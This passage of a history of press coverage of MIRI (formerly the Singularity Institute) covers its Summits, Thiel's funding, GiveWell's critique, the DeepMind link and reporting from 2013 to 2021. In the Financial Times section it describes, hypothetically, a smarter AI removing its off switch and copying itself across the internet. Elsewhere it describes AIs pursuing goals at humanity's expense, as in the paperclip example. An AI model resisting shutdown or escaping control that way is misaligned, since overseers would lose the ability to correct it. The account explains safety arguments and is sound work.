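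Forbes (2009) covered that year's New York Summit. Its reporter called Kurzweil the Singularity's "main man" and repeated his forecast that machines would pass human intelligence by 2029. The article identified the institute as the organizer and quoted its president, Michael Vassar, who said that people after the Singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish are in today's world". The quotation is more alarming than anything in the Associated Press report, but it includes no supporting argument. The institute gave a brief one in its 2012 newsletter, which explained that an advanced AI might displace civilization as a side effect of using up resources that people need, such as carbon, oxygen or physical space.

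Dates like 2029 are convenient for reporters, but the institute's own research gave reason to distrust them. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute examined 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for its arrival. Many of those dates were 15 to 25 years away when the predictions were made, whatever the decade, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Kurzweil's forecast in Forbes, at 20 years, fell within that range. Armstrong presented the results at the 2012 Summit, the last that the institute ran alone.

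Some writers distinguished Kurzweil from Yudkowsky. A writer for the Canadian magazine Maisonneuve (2010) explained that the Singularity didn't originate with Kurzweil. The writer began with a 1993 lecture by Vinge and named Yudkowsky as a young researcher who picked up the idea. By then, Kurzweil had also co-founded Singularity University, which had money from Google and NASA, as The Independent reported. This added to the confusion, because his name was associated with the university, while the Summit where reporters met him belonged to the institute.

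### Selling the conference

Singularity University announced on 6 December 2012 that it was acquiring the Summit. In that month's newsletter, Luke Muehlhauser said that the institute had spent twelve years mostly building a movement, and that its community was now big enough to supply researchers if the institute could afford to hire them. He summed this up as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a team working on friendly AI, which would not be used for daily operations. The institute expected to co-produce some later Summits. Anissimov left in January 2013.

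The newsletter also says the institute had argued since its founding in 2000 that smarter-than-human AI was a risk to human survival. This oversimplifies the history, since by Bourgon's account the founders did not see the danger at first.

MIRI's stated reasons for the new name included its image, but only among people it might hire. Besides the confusion with the university, it cited researchers' unease about a partisan-sounding name. It also said that the new name suited its move towards technical research, and it gave the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study as examples of names general enough to outlast a change of activity. The announcement doesn't mention the press, Kurzweil or transhumanism.

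A commenter in *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a discussion on LessWrong, wrote more bluntly that the word "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations". The commenter also passed on another reader's suggestion for a cooler name, the "Volcano Lair Doom Institute".

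## Peter Thiel and the question of money

Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who helped pay for the first Singularity Summit, co-founded PayPal and invested early in Facebook. He was a libertarian with unusual ideas about the future, and by 2011 he was the subject of long magazine features. Journalists who wrote about him came across the institute through his connection to it.

Earlier reporters had mostly left out the institute's funding. McCullagh didn't mention it in 2001, and Reason's report on the 2007 Summit explained the institute's goals but not who paid for it. Reason's interview *'Technology Is at the Center'* introduces Thiel as an adviser to the institute. In it, a writer for the magazine describes first meeting him at the party that launched the Summit, where perhaps a hundred guests drank wine in his San Francisco townhouse.

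Forbes reported in 2009 that Thiel had donated more than $100,000, but did not say over how many years. A weekend ticket to that year's Summit cost $498. If all of the roughly 800 attendees had paid full price, ticket sales would have brought in about $400,000 before expenses. Conferences usually let some people in for less, so the real figure was probably lower, but Thiel was clearly not the institute's only source of income.

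### Twelve pages on Thiel

George Packer's twelve-page profile of Thiel, *No Death, No Taxes*, appeared in The New Yorker in November 2011 with the subtitle "The Libertarian Futurism of a Silicon Valley Billionaire". The profile treats anything Thiel supports as evidence about Thiel. This is a sensible way to write about a rich man, since his gifts show what he cares about, but it's a poor way to learn about an organization he funds, because a donor's reasons for giving may differ from the recipient's purpose.

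Packer returned to Thiel in his 2013 book *The Unwinding*. The New York Review of Books quotes Packer's remark that libertarianism had the "prestige of abstract logic behind it", and says that as a child Thiel attended seven elementary schools, played competitive chess and read Tolkien's trilogy ten times. The remark would also fit the institute's argument, which starts from a few premises about goals and follows them to an extreme conclusion. The two arguments share a style but no premises, so a reader can reject either one and accept the other, though a critic of Thiel's politics might well distrust the institute because of the similar style.

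### The party in New York

Nitasha Tiku's "Faith, Hope, and Singularity: Entering the Matrix with New York's Futurist Set" appeared on the cover of the New York Observer in 2012. Tiku wrote about the rationalists as a social scene and treated the institute mainly as the cause they supported. She covered a party, the group's habit of cuddling in piles, its members' open relationships and Yudkowsky's online dating profile. She also gave Yudkowsky's IQ as 143 and portrayed him as messianic.

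Rationalists argued about the article online for days. Someone complained that the party had been private and that the guests hadn't known a reporter was there. Members from Toronto, London and Edinburgh did not recognize their groups in the article, though one of them thought it was close to what a tabloid would write about Berkeley. A member of the New York group cheerfully agreed that they did silly things because they were fun. Another reader was impressed that almost nothing in the article was false.

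Some of the people arguing were donors, and their comments are more useful for understanding the institute's funding than anything about the party. One said they gave despite several things, including the open relationships. Another, who had recently written the institute a substantial cheque, objected to Yudkowsky discussing his love life in a note to readers of his Harry Potter novel. This donor wanted to reduce the risk from AI, not fund a cult. A writer looking only for a billionaire would have missed ordinary supporters like these, who had found the institute through Yudkowsky's writing and worried about its image because they had helped fund it.

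### "Apocalyptic libertarians"

Sam Frank wrote about the same circle at much greater length for Harper's in *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015), subtitled "Among the apocalyptic libertarians of Silicon Valley". The title adapts a line from the film *The Terminator*. Frank opens at a Manhattan meeting in February 2014 about Ethereum, a planned network for running contracts and currencies without a central authority. A young man in the audience asks about "Skynet risk", a reference to the murderous computer in the same film.

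Frank calls himself a democratic-socialist introvert and describes his arrest on the Brooklyn Bridge during the 2011 Occupy Wall Street protests. Some months later he came across a student's transcripts of Thiel's Stanford lectures, which cast company founders as the saviours of the world. He found the rhetoric repellent but kept reading. He quotes Thiel's 2009 statement, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible". Frank's article is about how people without power can organize themselves, and Thiel represents the answer he dislikes, rule by a gifted few.

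Frank reached the institute through Michael Vassar, who approached him at a futurist conference in June 2013. Vassar had resigned as the institute's president early in 2012 to start MetaMed, a company that sold personalized medical research for $25,000 and up. He told Frank that Yudkowsky was "actually incomprehensibly smart". A month later Frank visited the MIRI office in Berkeley, where young men lay on beanbags among whiteboards covered in equations. Frank wore a T-shirt printed with a summary of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Yudkowsky asked whether the shirt reflected Frank's abilities, then talked about probability and game theory for eight minutes. Frank describes him grimacing as if he weren't quite in control of his face. Frank leaves out the mathematics and quotes only the long-term aim, which was to work out how to make a self-improving AI that stays stable and benevolent,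 and then to build it.

Even so, Frank explains the danger better than McCullagh or the Associated Press did. He uses a thought experiment that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom devised in 2003, about a superintelligence whose highest goal is to make paperclips. As it improved itself, it might take apart human bodies, and later everything else, for their atoms. Frank points out that such a machine could be dangerous without hating people, simply because it was indifferent to them, a point most short accounts leave out.

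Frank also raises an objection of his own to Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a friendly AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together", and then act on that. Yudkowsky called this coherent extrapolated volition. Its appeal is that nobody has to settle moral philosophy before building the machine. Frank asks whether even one person's wishes would be consistent after such a process, let alone everyone's. The word "coherent" refers to Yudkowsky's condition that the AI act only where the improved wishes agreed. This only partly answers Frank's question, because if they agreed on very little, the AI would have little to guide it.

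Frank then says that AI researchers do not agree that runaway self-improvement is possible, or that a heroic team of rationalists would be the best defence against it. This was fair in 2015, but he names no researcher and gives no reasons. The closest thing to an expert doubter is a Google scientist who worked on neural networks, Frank's roommate at a workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a sister organization that taught reasoning skills. He called the participants the nicest people you could meet and asked whether effective, rational people would be there at all. These remarks are about the participants and do not address the argument about AI.

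### Where Thiel's money appears in Harper's

Frank's article mentions Thiel's money several times. He had put $500,000 into MetaMed, he funded Leverage Research, a group with a plan of nearly 300 steps for perfecting the world, and he paid young people $100,000 each to leave university. Frank also reports that Yudkowsky got to know Thiel at a Foresight Institute dinner in 2005 and asked him to speak at the first Summit. The next sentence is "The institute's paid staff grew." Frank never says that Thiel gave the institute money, although Forbes had reported it more than five years earlier. Readers will correctly infer that he did, but they can't tell how much of the institute's funding came from him.

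Frank explains the institute's support differently, crediting Yudkowsky's skill as a writer at least as much as his technical ability. He writes that its annual revenue passed $1 million for the first time in 2012. The article's survey figures support his emphasis on the writing. Of the 1,636 people who answered a 2013 survey of LessWrong readers, a quarter had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Respondents ranked unfriendly AI third among likely catastrophes, behind an engineered pandemic and environmental collapse, so not all of the site's readers had adopted the institute's view.

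Frank's political claim is weaker. Near the end he writes that Thiel, Vassar and Yudkowsky all "take it on faith" that corporate capitalism, left alone a little longer, will make everyone rich. Thiel's lectures are good evidence that he believes this, but Yudkowsky's quoted remarks in the article are about mathematics, his novel, friendly AI and the Enlightenment, not capitalism. Frank also uses the survey to suggest a political leaning among readers. He gives a long, funny description of those who called themselves reactionaries, but there were 40 of them, or 2.4 percent. He doesn't say how many readers were libertarians, although the word is in his subtitle.

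The label had some basis, since in 2001 Yudkowsky expected government to get in the way. It fits the institute poorly now that it asks governments to stop the AI industry from building superintelligence.

Frank ends with Vitalik Buterin, the young inventor of Ethereum, whom he interviewed at Harvard in the spring of 2014. He presents Ethereum as a possible alternative to Thiel's elite, a way for groups such as the Occupy protesters to govern themselves by shared rules. Buterin had read Yudkowsky's essays and his Harry Potter novel, and would soon receive one of Thiel's $100,000 fellowships. When Frank asked about Skynet, Buterin called it "a fun joke." Three years later, Buterin was an important donor to the institute.

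### What the institute's funding looked like

The table gives the main sources of income by period. The figures come from *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* unless the table credits them to Forbes or Harper's. A dash means the entry gives a source but no sum.

| Period | Source of money | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | Brian and Sabine Atkins, the co-founders; public donations from April 2001 | – |
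| 2005–06 | Matching gift led by Thiel | up to $100,000 |
| By 2009 | Thiel's gifts in total, according to Forbes | more than $100,000 |
| 2012 | All income, according to Harper's | more than $1 million |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3.75 million |
| 2017 | Cryptocurrency donors, including Buterin | – |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy; Survival and Flourishing Fund | – |
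| 2020 | Open Philanthropy, over two years | $7.7 million |
| 2021 | Cryptocurrency donors, including Buterin | – |
| 2025 | Public fundraiser with matched donations | – |

In the 2005–06 challenge, which ran from 20 December to 19 February, the institute received matching money only to the extent that others donated. If they gave the full $100,000, as the chronology indicates, the challenge raised $200,000, of which Thiel supplied at most half.

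Thiel's share of the institute's income in the years the features appeared is harder to determine. The institute's income was below $1 million in 2011, when Packer's profile appeared, and above it in 2012, the year of Tiku's. Another gift of $100,000 would have been more than a tenth of the institute's income in 2011 and less than a tenth in 2012. To supply half of the 2012 income, he would have had to give more than $500,000 that year, which is more than he put into MetaMed. He may have come close. The *Timeline* calls him a key donor who gave significant support for many years, but it lists the dates of his big donations among its unanswered questions.

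These figures are consistent with Thiel being the largest single donor of that period, but they can't show that the institute depended on him. A reporter could have asked the institute what share of its funding came from him, or looked for the answer in its tax filings.

The institute's funding is much clearer after 2016. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grants to the institute in 2016, 2017 and 2020 total almost $12 million, well over a hundred times the match of 2005–06. Moskovitz has been a large donor to the Democratic Party. A writer who judged the institute by the politics of its richest backer would have placed it on the libertarian right in 2011 and on the centre-left in 2020, even though its central argument about superintelligence had barely changed.

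Some writers named the wrong backer. On 31 January 2013, mathbabe (2013), a blog about mathematics and data, reported "a serious relationship" between Google's founders and the institute. It cited a 2010 New York Times article about the institute's "opening". The institute was already ten years old by then, so the article was almost certainly about Singularity University, which did have money from Google. The institute announced its new name in January 2013, partly to stop people confusing it with the university.

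### A funder who declined

The most careful public assessment of the institute in these years came from GiveWell, which was deciding whether to recommend it to donors. GiveWell researches charities and publishes a short list of those it thinks do the most good for the money. Its readers had asked about the institute several times by June 2010, when GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) said its writer knew the subject only from two blogs and conversations with Vassar. The writer was drawn to the community because many of its members thought analytically about how to do good.

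Two years later Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, published a full answer, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). GiveWell had previously kept to areas such as international aid, but its new project, GiveWell Labs, could consider any cause, so the institute was no longer out of scope. Karnofsky wrote that GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the institute. He posted this only on LessWrong because he believed everyone who cared would see it there.

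Karnofsky had three objections to the institute's reasoning. He thought that an AI built to maximize a "friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous even if experts had checked the goal, since a small error could be fatal and nobody could test the design safely first. He also thought the institute's picture of the future needed many separate things to be true at once, so it was less likely than it sounded. His best-known objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool.

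Karnofsky used Google Maps as an example of a tool. The program works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best route and then drive the car. He suggested that people could build a very powerful AI as a tool. It would calculate which action would best serve some purpose, show the result and its reasoning in a form people could understand, and stop. Nobody would carry out a plan that looked monstrous, so the designers would not need to get the machine's goals exactly right.

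Yudkowsky replied in June 2012 that drivers can judge a route because they know what a good one looks like and the options are all similar. A superintelligent machine's plan for curing a disease, he argued, might involve thousands of steps with effects that no human reader could foresee. To summarize the plan honestly, the machine would need a model of which effects people would care about, and building that model is much of the problem of making AI friendly. He added that few people who had thought about advanced AI had proposed the tool design, so the institute could not fairly be blamed for lacking a ready answer.

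His reply is convincing about plans that nobody can check, but less so about the many useful questions whose answers people can check. Karnofsky's tool would work well on those questions and might help researchers prepare for harder cases. The reply also doesn't address Karnofsky's complaint that the institute should have discussed the idea long before a charity evaluator raised it.

Karnofsky also questioned whether donors should back the organization itself. He pointed to its few impressive endorsements and its lack of accomplishments that an outsider could judge, and he doubted its staff's confidence that they reasoned better than other people. Muehlhauser's reply in July conceded much of this. He argued that the institute had been badly run in the past but was improving, and that its problems were a reason to fix it rather than to stop funding it. In November the institute began the mathematical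 workshops that grew into its research programme, an attempt to produce the kind of work Karnofsky had found missing.

Neither Tiku nor Frank examined the institute's reasoning this closely, although Frank came nearer. Karnofsky had advantages over both. He had followed the community for years, his readers already knew the vocabulary, and he didn't have to set a scene. He also had a practical question to answer, whether more money would do any good, and he could not answer it with details about Yudkowsky's schooling and dating profile.

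GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy, MIRI's biggest known funder. Karnofsky, who had criticized MIRI and turned it down in 2012, helped lead Open Philanthropy. Its staff recorded strong reservations about MIRI's technical research when they approved the $500,000 grant in 2016, but they approved a much larger one the next year. This counts against the idea that MIRI's money came only from people who were already believers.

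### Thiel, Yudkowsky and DeepMind

Critics also cite Thiel when they charge that the institute helped start the AI race it now wants to stop. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were founding DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build AI with general human-level ability. Both appear in MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a list of talks from the conferences. Hassabis spoke about combining brain science with machine learning as "a new approach to AGI", or artificial general intelligence. Legg joined Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel on a panel about narrow and general intelligence.

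According to the usual story, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who became one of the company's first investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and it became one of the world's leading AI laboratories. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by helping DeepMind get funding when few investors took AGI seriously. Altman was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was racing DeepMind and it suited him if the best-known critic of that race had helped to start it.

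The charge depends on what would have happened without the introduction. Hassabis has said that he went to the Summit hoping to meet Thiel and got his attention by talking about chess, which Thiel had played competitively as a boy. If so, Yudkowsky made it easier for the founders to meet Thiel, but they might have met him anyway at a conference he helped pay for. They might also have found another investor, though perhaps later and on worse terms, and nobody can say how much time the introduction saved.

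The institute can also answer that in 2010 it was planning to build a friendly AGI itself, not trying to prevent AGI, so two founders who took its worries seriously looked like better people to fund than most. This clears Yudkowsky of hypocrisy but doesn't change the consequences. In his present view, a well-funded laboratory with safety-minded founders is still trying to build the thing that would kill everyone, and its success encouraged others to compete.

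Altman's broader point, that Yudkowsky's writing got many people interested in AGI, is harder to rebut than the story about Thiel. For years, clever, ambitious people read in the essays and heard at the Summits that superintelligence was possible and would matter more than anything else. Some went into safety research, and others set out to build superintelligence.

Frank could have used this history in his Harper's article, since Google had bought DeepMind about a year before it appeared, but he didn't mention the company. He treated Thiel's money as a clue to the politics of the people around the institute, though one of the institute's largest effects on AI may have been Thiel's investment in DeepMind.

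## A mathematics institute in the press, 2013–2021

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and in the same year famous people began to voice the worry that MIRI had been raising for more than a decade. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who devised the paperclip thought experiment, published *Superintelligence*, which reached the New York Times bestseller list. *Artificial intelligence*, John Thornhill's (2016) profile of Bostrom for the Financial Times, quotes some of the people who voiced the worry after him. Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Elon Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Bill Gates strongly recommended *Superintelligence*.

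Bostrom's argument closely resembled the one Yudkowsky had been making for about fifteen years in emails and online essays, but Bostrom had a post at Oxford and had written a careful book. This helped MIRI, because reporters no longer had to treat the worry as one man's eccentricity and had better-known people to quote.

### Four corrections to the Financial Times

Richard Waters wrote about MIRI and others in "Artificial intelligence: machine v man", a Financial Times story of 31 October 2014. His source at MIRI was its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, who replied on MIRI's website the same day, calling the story a good piece before correcting four of its lines. Waters had included some of the argument that Yudkowsky, in 2001, complained McCullagh had left out.

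Waters began by writing that computers "will soon become more intelligent than us". In his reply on the MIRI site, Muehlhauser said that few experts he knew expected this to happen soon. He cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2024, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2070. He and Bostrom put more weight on later years. He wanted work to start in 2014 because he thought the problem would take several decades to solve. The limits of current AI therefore don't rebut his argument, though they may seem to if readers think it depends on AI arriving soon.

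Waters also reported that only five people in the world were working on keeping such machines friendly. Muehlhauser explained that he had reached this number by adding up most of the working hours of Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares at MIRI and of Stuart Armstrong at Oxford, plus a little time from others who did such research on the side. He had counted only technical work on AI that radically improves itself, and only work that shared his idea of a good outcome. Many more people worked on the safety of existing systems. The number therefore depended partly on MIRI's own definition of the problem.

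In Waters's version, a superintelligent machine would see its creators as "mere collections of matter". Muehlhauser replied that the machine would know how people differ from rocks. A machine programmed to maximize Shell's stock price would keep doing so despite knowing this, and taking over the world would help it do that. An AI told to maximize human happiness might lock everyone in padded cells with a heroin drip. It would understand that people hated this, but nobody had programmed it to do what people want. The difference matters because a machine might correct a misjudgment about people as it got smarter, but it would have no error to correct if it understood them and had other goals.

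The most quotable line in the story was "We're toying with the intelligence of the gods. And there isn't an off switch." Waters attributed it to Muehlhauser, who was "pretty sure" he had never said anything so succinct. Muehlhauser pointed out that there is an off switch today, but said a much smarter AI would probably remove it and copy itself across the internet to be surer of achieving its goals, unless researchers solved the problem they called corrigibility. His one-sentence explanation contains the main idea of the off-switch paper that MIRI's researchers published in 2015.

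### An Oxford professor joins MIRI by mistake

Adrienne LaFrance used MIRI as a source in "Building Robots With Better Morals Than Humans", which The Atlantic published in January 2015. She reported its researchers' doubts about forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, which fits Muehlhauser's objection to "soon". In a passage that the blog Afflictor reproduced, she quoted a paper by "MIRI researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom", though Bostrom ran a separate organization, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper was most likely *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), published in the philosophy journal Think.

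In the passage, Muehlhauser and Bostrom use Yudkowsky's example from the 2007 Summit of ancient Greeks who build their own values into machines. The reasoning was the same, but the example carried more authority in The Atlantic because it came from a published paper co-written by an Oxford philosopher. The remedy in the passage, the extrapolated volition that Frank questioned in Harper's, is also Yudkowsky's, but the passage doesn't name him.

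The example is a fair account of a philosophical difficulty, but it isn't mathematics, and it's easy to misread. Afflictor concluded that since human morality has room to develop, machines' morality needs room too. Muehlhauser and Bostrom more cautiously suggested that a machine should work out how *human* values would develop, which doesn't involve trusting the machine's own moral growth.

### Articles about Bostrom and Musk

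Paul Ford's February 2015 article in MIT Technology Review is about the idea of dangerous AI and why it frightens people. In the part that Longreads (2015) reprinted, Ford moves from Alan Turing through HAL, *WarGames* and *Westworld* to Vinge and Kurzweil, and then to Hawking and Musk. MIRI does not appear in this passage. Ford reports that Musk, after reading Bostrom's book, gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, and he warns readers not to confuse it with Bostrom's centre. MIRI was a third organization with a similar purpose, and its annual income had first passed $1 million only three years earlier.

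The Future of Life Institute, which received Musk's money, knew MIRI's work. In a survey of research topics, it thanked "Nate Soares and MIRI for their technical agenda", along with a workshop at Oxford that had analysed the agenda. In October 2015 it published a profile of MIRI. Although the institute was sympathetic, *MIRI* (2015) opens with Skynet and HAL, apparently because this was the quickest way to tell a general reader what the subject was. The profile then calls the conscious, murderous machine a cliché and cites prominent experts in computer science, psychology and economics for a more banal version of the threat.

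AI safety groups had little control over the headlines about them. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* defended a letter on AI safety that the Future of Life Institute had just released. Its writer found the letter "remarkably even-handed" and accused CNET and BBC News of turning it into a scare.

The New Yorker published Raffi Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom, "The Doomsday Invention", in November 2015. It treats MIRI as historical background, describing founders who had wanted to hasten AI and who later, in Silicon Valley, worked on dangers that most scientists in the field ignored. Thornhill's profile of Bostrom, eight months later, mentions neither MIRI nor Yudkowsky. Thornhill describes Bostrom's purple socks and his time as a stand-up comedian in London, the kind of detail that earlier reporters had given about Yudkowsky, but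 Bostrom also has a doctorate and more than 200 papers.

The main skeptic Thornhill quoted was an Oxford colleague of Bostrom's who didn't want to criticize him publicly. The colleague wouldn't put runaway superintelligence among the top ten threats to humanity and called it "a second half of the 21st century problem". McCullagh had also relied on an unnamed academic, who dismissed Yudkowsky's draft as worthless. Bostrom's colleague was much politer and disagreed with him less than it seems, since Muehlhauser had already written, in his reply on MIRI's website, that AI scientists mostly expected human-level AI to be an issue for the second half of the century. They disagreed over whether to start work early. Bostrom answered that it makes sense to prepare whether the risk is 1 percent or 80 percent. That argument is persuasive for a small research budget but much less so for expensive measures,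 and in 2016 Bostrom himself thought regulation premature.

By 2017 journalists were treating Musk himself as a story. Maureen Dowd wrote about his fear of AI in Vanity Fair, and Fortune (2017) recommended her article to readers who wanted to understand his motives. Fortune described OpenAI, which Musk had helped fund, as an "ethics think tank". A business reader could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI was the place where people worked on AI safety.

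### A mattress and a rocket ship

Sanjena Sathian visited MIRI in Berkeley for *Why you should care* (2016), a survey of thinkers about technology that the online magazine OZY headlined "The Most Important Philosophers of Our Time Reside in Silicon Valley". The article begins with MIRI. She describes six researchers in a cramped office, with whiteboards covered in figures and a mattress on the floor for emergency naps. She doesn't mention Yudkowsky. Soares, the executive director at the time, speaks for MIRI. When she asked whether he would teach machines to think or stop murderous robots, he kept telling her that the work was much more basic than that.

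Sathian makes a comparison instead of explaining the mathematics, saying that MIRI's staff are "still inventing calculus" that might one day help someone make the tools to build a rocket. She is right about how far the work was from any finished machine, and Soares later used a similar comparison, with Faraday and Maxwell. But she doesn't tell readers what the calculus is for. Earlier in the article she sums up the hopes and fears about AI in two lines, giving the fear as "unfriendly AI, self-explanatory". The term needed explaining, because most people would take "unfriendly" to mean hostile, and MIRI's researchers did not mean that.

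Sathian says that Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped found Skype, advised MIRI. She doesn't say who funded MIRI, though she gives funding figures for OpenAI (about $1 billion) and the AI company Vicarious (more than $70 million).

Sathian gave critics more room than most journalists did. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning expert and co-founder of Coursera, had told another journalist that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Ng was joking that it was too early to worry, and Soares replied in the article that if it seems too early to think about something, "it's probably slightly too late". Neither remark is an argument, because the case for starting early depends on how long the problem takes to solve. Muehlhauser had put that at several decades, and nobody in Sathian's article gives an estimate. Shannon Vallor, a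 philosopher at Santa Clara University, complained of "great big moonshot, optimistic ideas about the future" and asked about present problems. Her question is a good one, but "optimistic" is a poor description of an institute that expected disaster by default.

Scott Phoenix, a co-founder of Vicarious, made the most substantial objection. He compared MIRI to a "political think tank" that builds safety nets, most of which nobody will use, and said that people learn to make AI safe by making AI. He had a commercial interest in this view, but Tymes and Gingell had said much the same on the Extropians list in 2001 without one. MIRI partly accepted the point in 2017, when it hired engineers and began to experiment with software.

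### Yudkowsky answers at length

John Horgan, who had called the 2008 Summit a revival meeting, gave Yudkowsky thousands of words in his Scientific American interview. His introduction is unfriendly but also rather affectionate. Horgan likens Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines to the geneticist Francis Collins's belief in the resurrection of Jesus, and credits Yudkowsky with the charm and arrogance of the self-taught. He admits that an earlier interview, in 2008, went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. Asked this time how he and Kurzweil differed, Yudkowsky said that nobody could use the growth of computing power to predict when AI would arrive, that he doubted people would merge with machines to become the first superintelligences, and that he no longer used the word "Singularity" because it had too many meanings.

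Horgan then asked why he was wrong to call the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can settle a question about computer science by psychoanalysing the people who ask it. He described an AI that improves itself by some amount, after which the improved version can find a further improvement *k* times as large. If *k* stays above 1 for long enough, the gains grow until they produce superintelligence. If *k* is below 1, they shrink away. In an invented example, a first gain of 10 points with *k* at 0.5 leads to gains of 5, 2.5 and so on, which never total more than 20. With *k* at 1.5, the gains are 10, 15, 22.5 and so on, and the total passes 1,000 in the tenth round.

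Yudkowsky offered evidence against a fizzle. Extra hardware and software kept improving chess programs after they had overtaken human players. Human ancestors became far cleverer than chimpanzees without vastly larger brains, and signals in the brain travel at about a millionth of the speed of light. The chess and nerve examples are good evidence that human ability is not a ceiling, but weaker evidence about *k*, because chess programs didn't redesign themselves. Evolution is more relevant because it suggests that small changes to brains kept bringing gains, but natural selection made those changes, not the brains themselves. He agreed that the debate wasn't simple and referred readers to a longer paper.

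Horgan also liked to think that superintelligent beings would be nonviolent, because they would see that violence is stupid. Waters's phrase about "mere collections of matter" encourages the same mistake. Yudkowsky answered that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips is not making an error, because it is "computing the answer to a different question" from the one people ask when they wonder what they should do. He also described a possible world in which MIRI's efforts turned out to be pointless, and counted the cost in mosquito nets the money could have bought.

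So Horgan's interview presents almost the whole argument, including the case against it, while Sathian gave readers its conclusion and a disagreement about timing. But the interview format also meant that Horgan brought in no expert to test the claims about evolution or chess, seldom followed up, and left in terms such as "terminal values" that a reporter would have cut or explained.

The mathematics is missing even here. Horgan didn't ask about it, and Yudkowsky barely touched on it, though he discussed the tax system, copyright and the heat death of the universe. The closest he came was mentioning the general problem of building AI that "stably" wants particular things as it improves itself. He gave no example of a result or of a difficulty that MIRI's researchers had met, although the off-switch problem would have been a suitable one.

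Asked what he would do as king of the world, he said he would make hiring people as easy as it was in 1900 and replace minimum wages with wage subsidies, though he would keep some safety nets. This answer supports Frank's word "libertarian" better than anything Frank quoted from him. He also said that no law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long, which is close to the opposite of MIRI's present position. He preferred a well-paid research project on an island, where scientists could work without publishing results that might bring disaster closer.

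### Russell, Bostrom and a blog

MIRI adopted part of that plan in 2018, when it stopped publishing most of its research. Its place in the press had already begun to shrink. In March 2017 Michael Shermer's column in Scientific American named Hawking and Gates and then quoted "computer scientist Eliezer Yudkowsky" on a mind that thinks a million times faster than a brain. The quotation came from a 2008 paper, and Bailey had reported the same calculation from the 2007 Summit. "Computer scientist" sounds more conventional than "decision theorist", the title Yudkowsky usually uses.

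Reporters who wanted an AI expert increasingly went to Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote a standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig. Dafoe and Russell (2016) defended concern about existential risk from AI in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. Waters, who had gone to Muehlhauser in 2014, interviewed Russell for the Financial Times podcast *When machines outsmart their human designers* (2017). The podcast's description calls Russell "one of the first researchers to sound the alarm bell". That is defensible if "researcher" means a professor of computer science, but Yudkowsky's treatise came out sixteen years before the podcast.

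Russell's book *Human Compatible* appeared in 2019, and he adapted a chapter for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Writing under his own name, he made the case to readers who might have dismissed it from anyone outside the profession. *The real reason we’re afraid of robots*, a 2020 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, presented Bostrom and the historian Yuval Noah Harari as the worried scholars.

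The New York Times mentioned MIRI in a February 2021 article about Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists, and the people around it. The New York Observer's 2012 article had similarly focused on a party.

### Too hard to report, or no longer asking

The work was hard to report. Most of it consisted of theorems about idealized reasoners, with no product to photograph, and a journalist who wanted to judge it needed help from one of the few people qualified to do so. Sathian, who visited, offered a comparison. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Muehlhauser had described the off-switch problem in a sentence in 2014, and Soares and colleagues had used a toaster to illustrate their objection to penalizing deception. A reporter could have used either, though much of the rest, such as logical induction, would have been harder to explain in a newspaper paragraph.

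There is more direct evidence that MIRI stopped seeking attention. It gave up the Summit at the end of 2012, and its media director left the next month. Soares told Sathian not to expect too much, and in 2018 he said that alignment research did not mean outreach. He then stopped releasing results, which a reporter would have needed for a story about mathematics. But in the middle of the decade MIRI's staff answered journalists' questions fairly willingly, and the resulting articles contain no more mathematics than the later ones. MIRI's reluctance therefore better explains why there were so few articles after 2018 than why the earlier ones were shallow.

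Neither explanation accounts for the articles of 2016 and 2017 that covered MIRI's subject without mentioning MIRI. By then a reporter could get the warning about AI from a professor at Oxford or Berkeley, without having to explain an unusual founder or vouch for an unfamiliar institute.

MIRI returned to the news in 2023, when its leaders again wanted public attention. Its theorems were no easier to explain than before, which suggests that it had received little coverage earlier in good part because it hadn't sought any. The comparison is imperfect, because by 2023 millions of people had used ChatGPT and editors were looking for someone who would tell readers to fear AI.

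## The Time essay of March 2023 and its headlines

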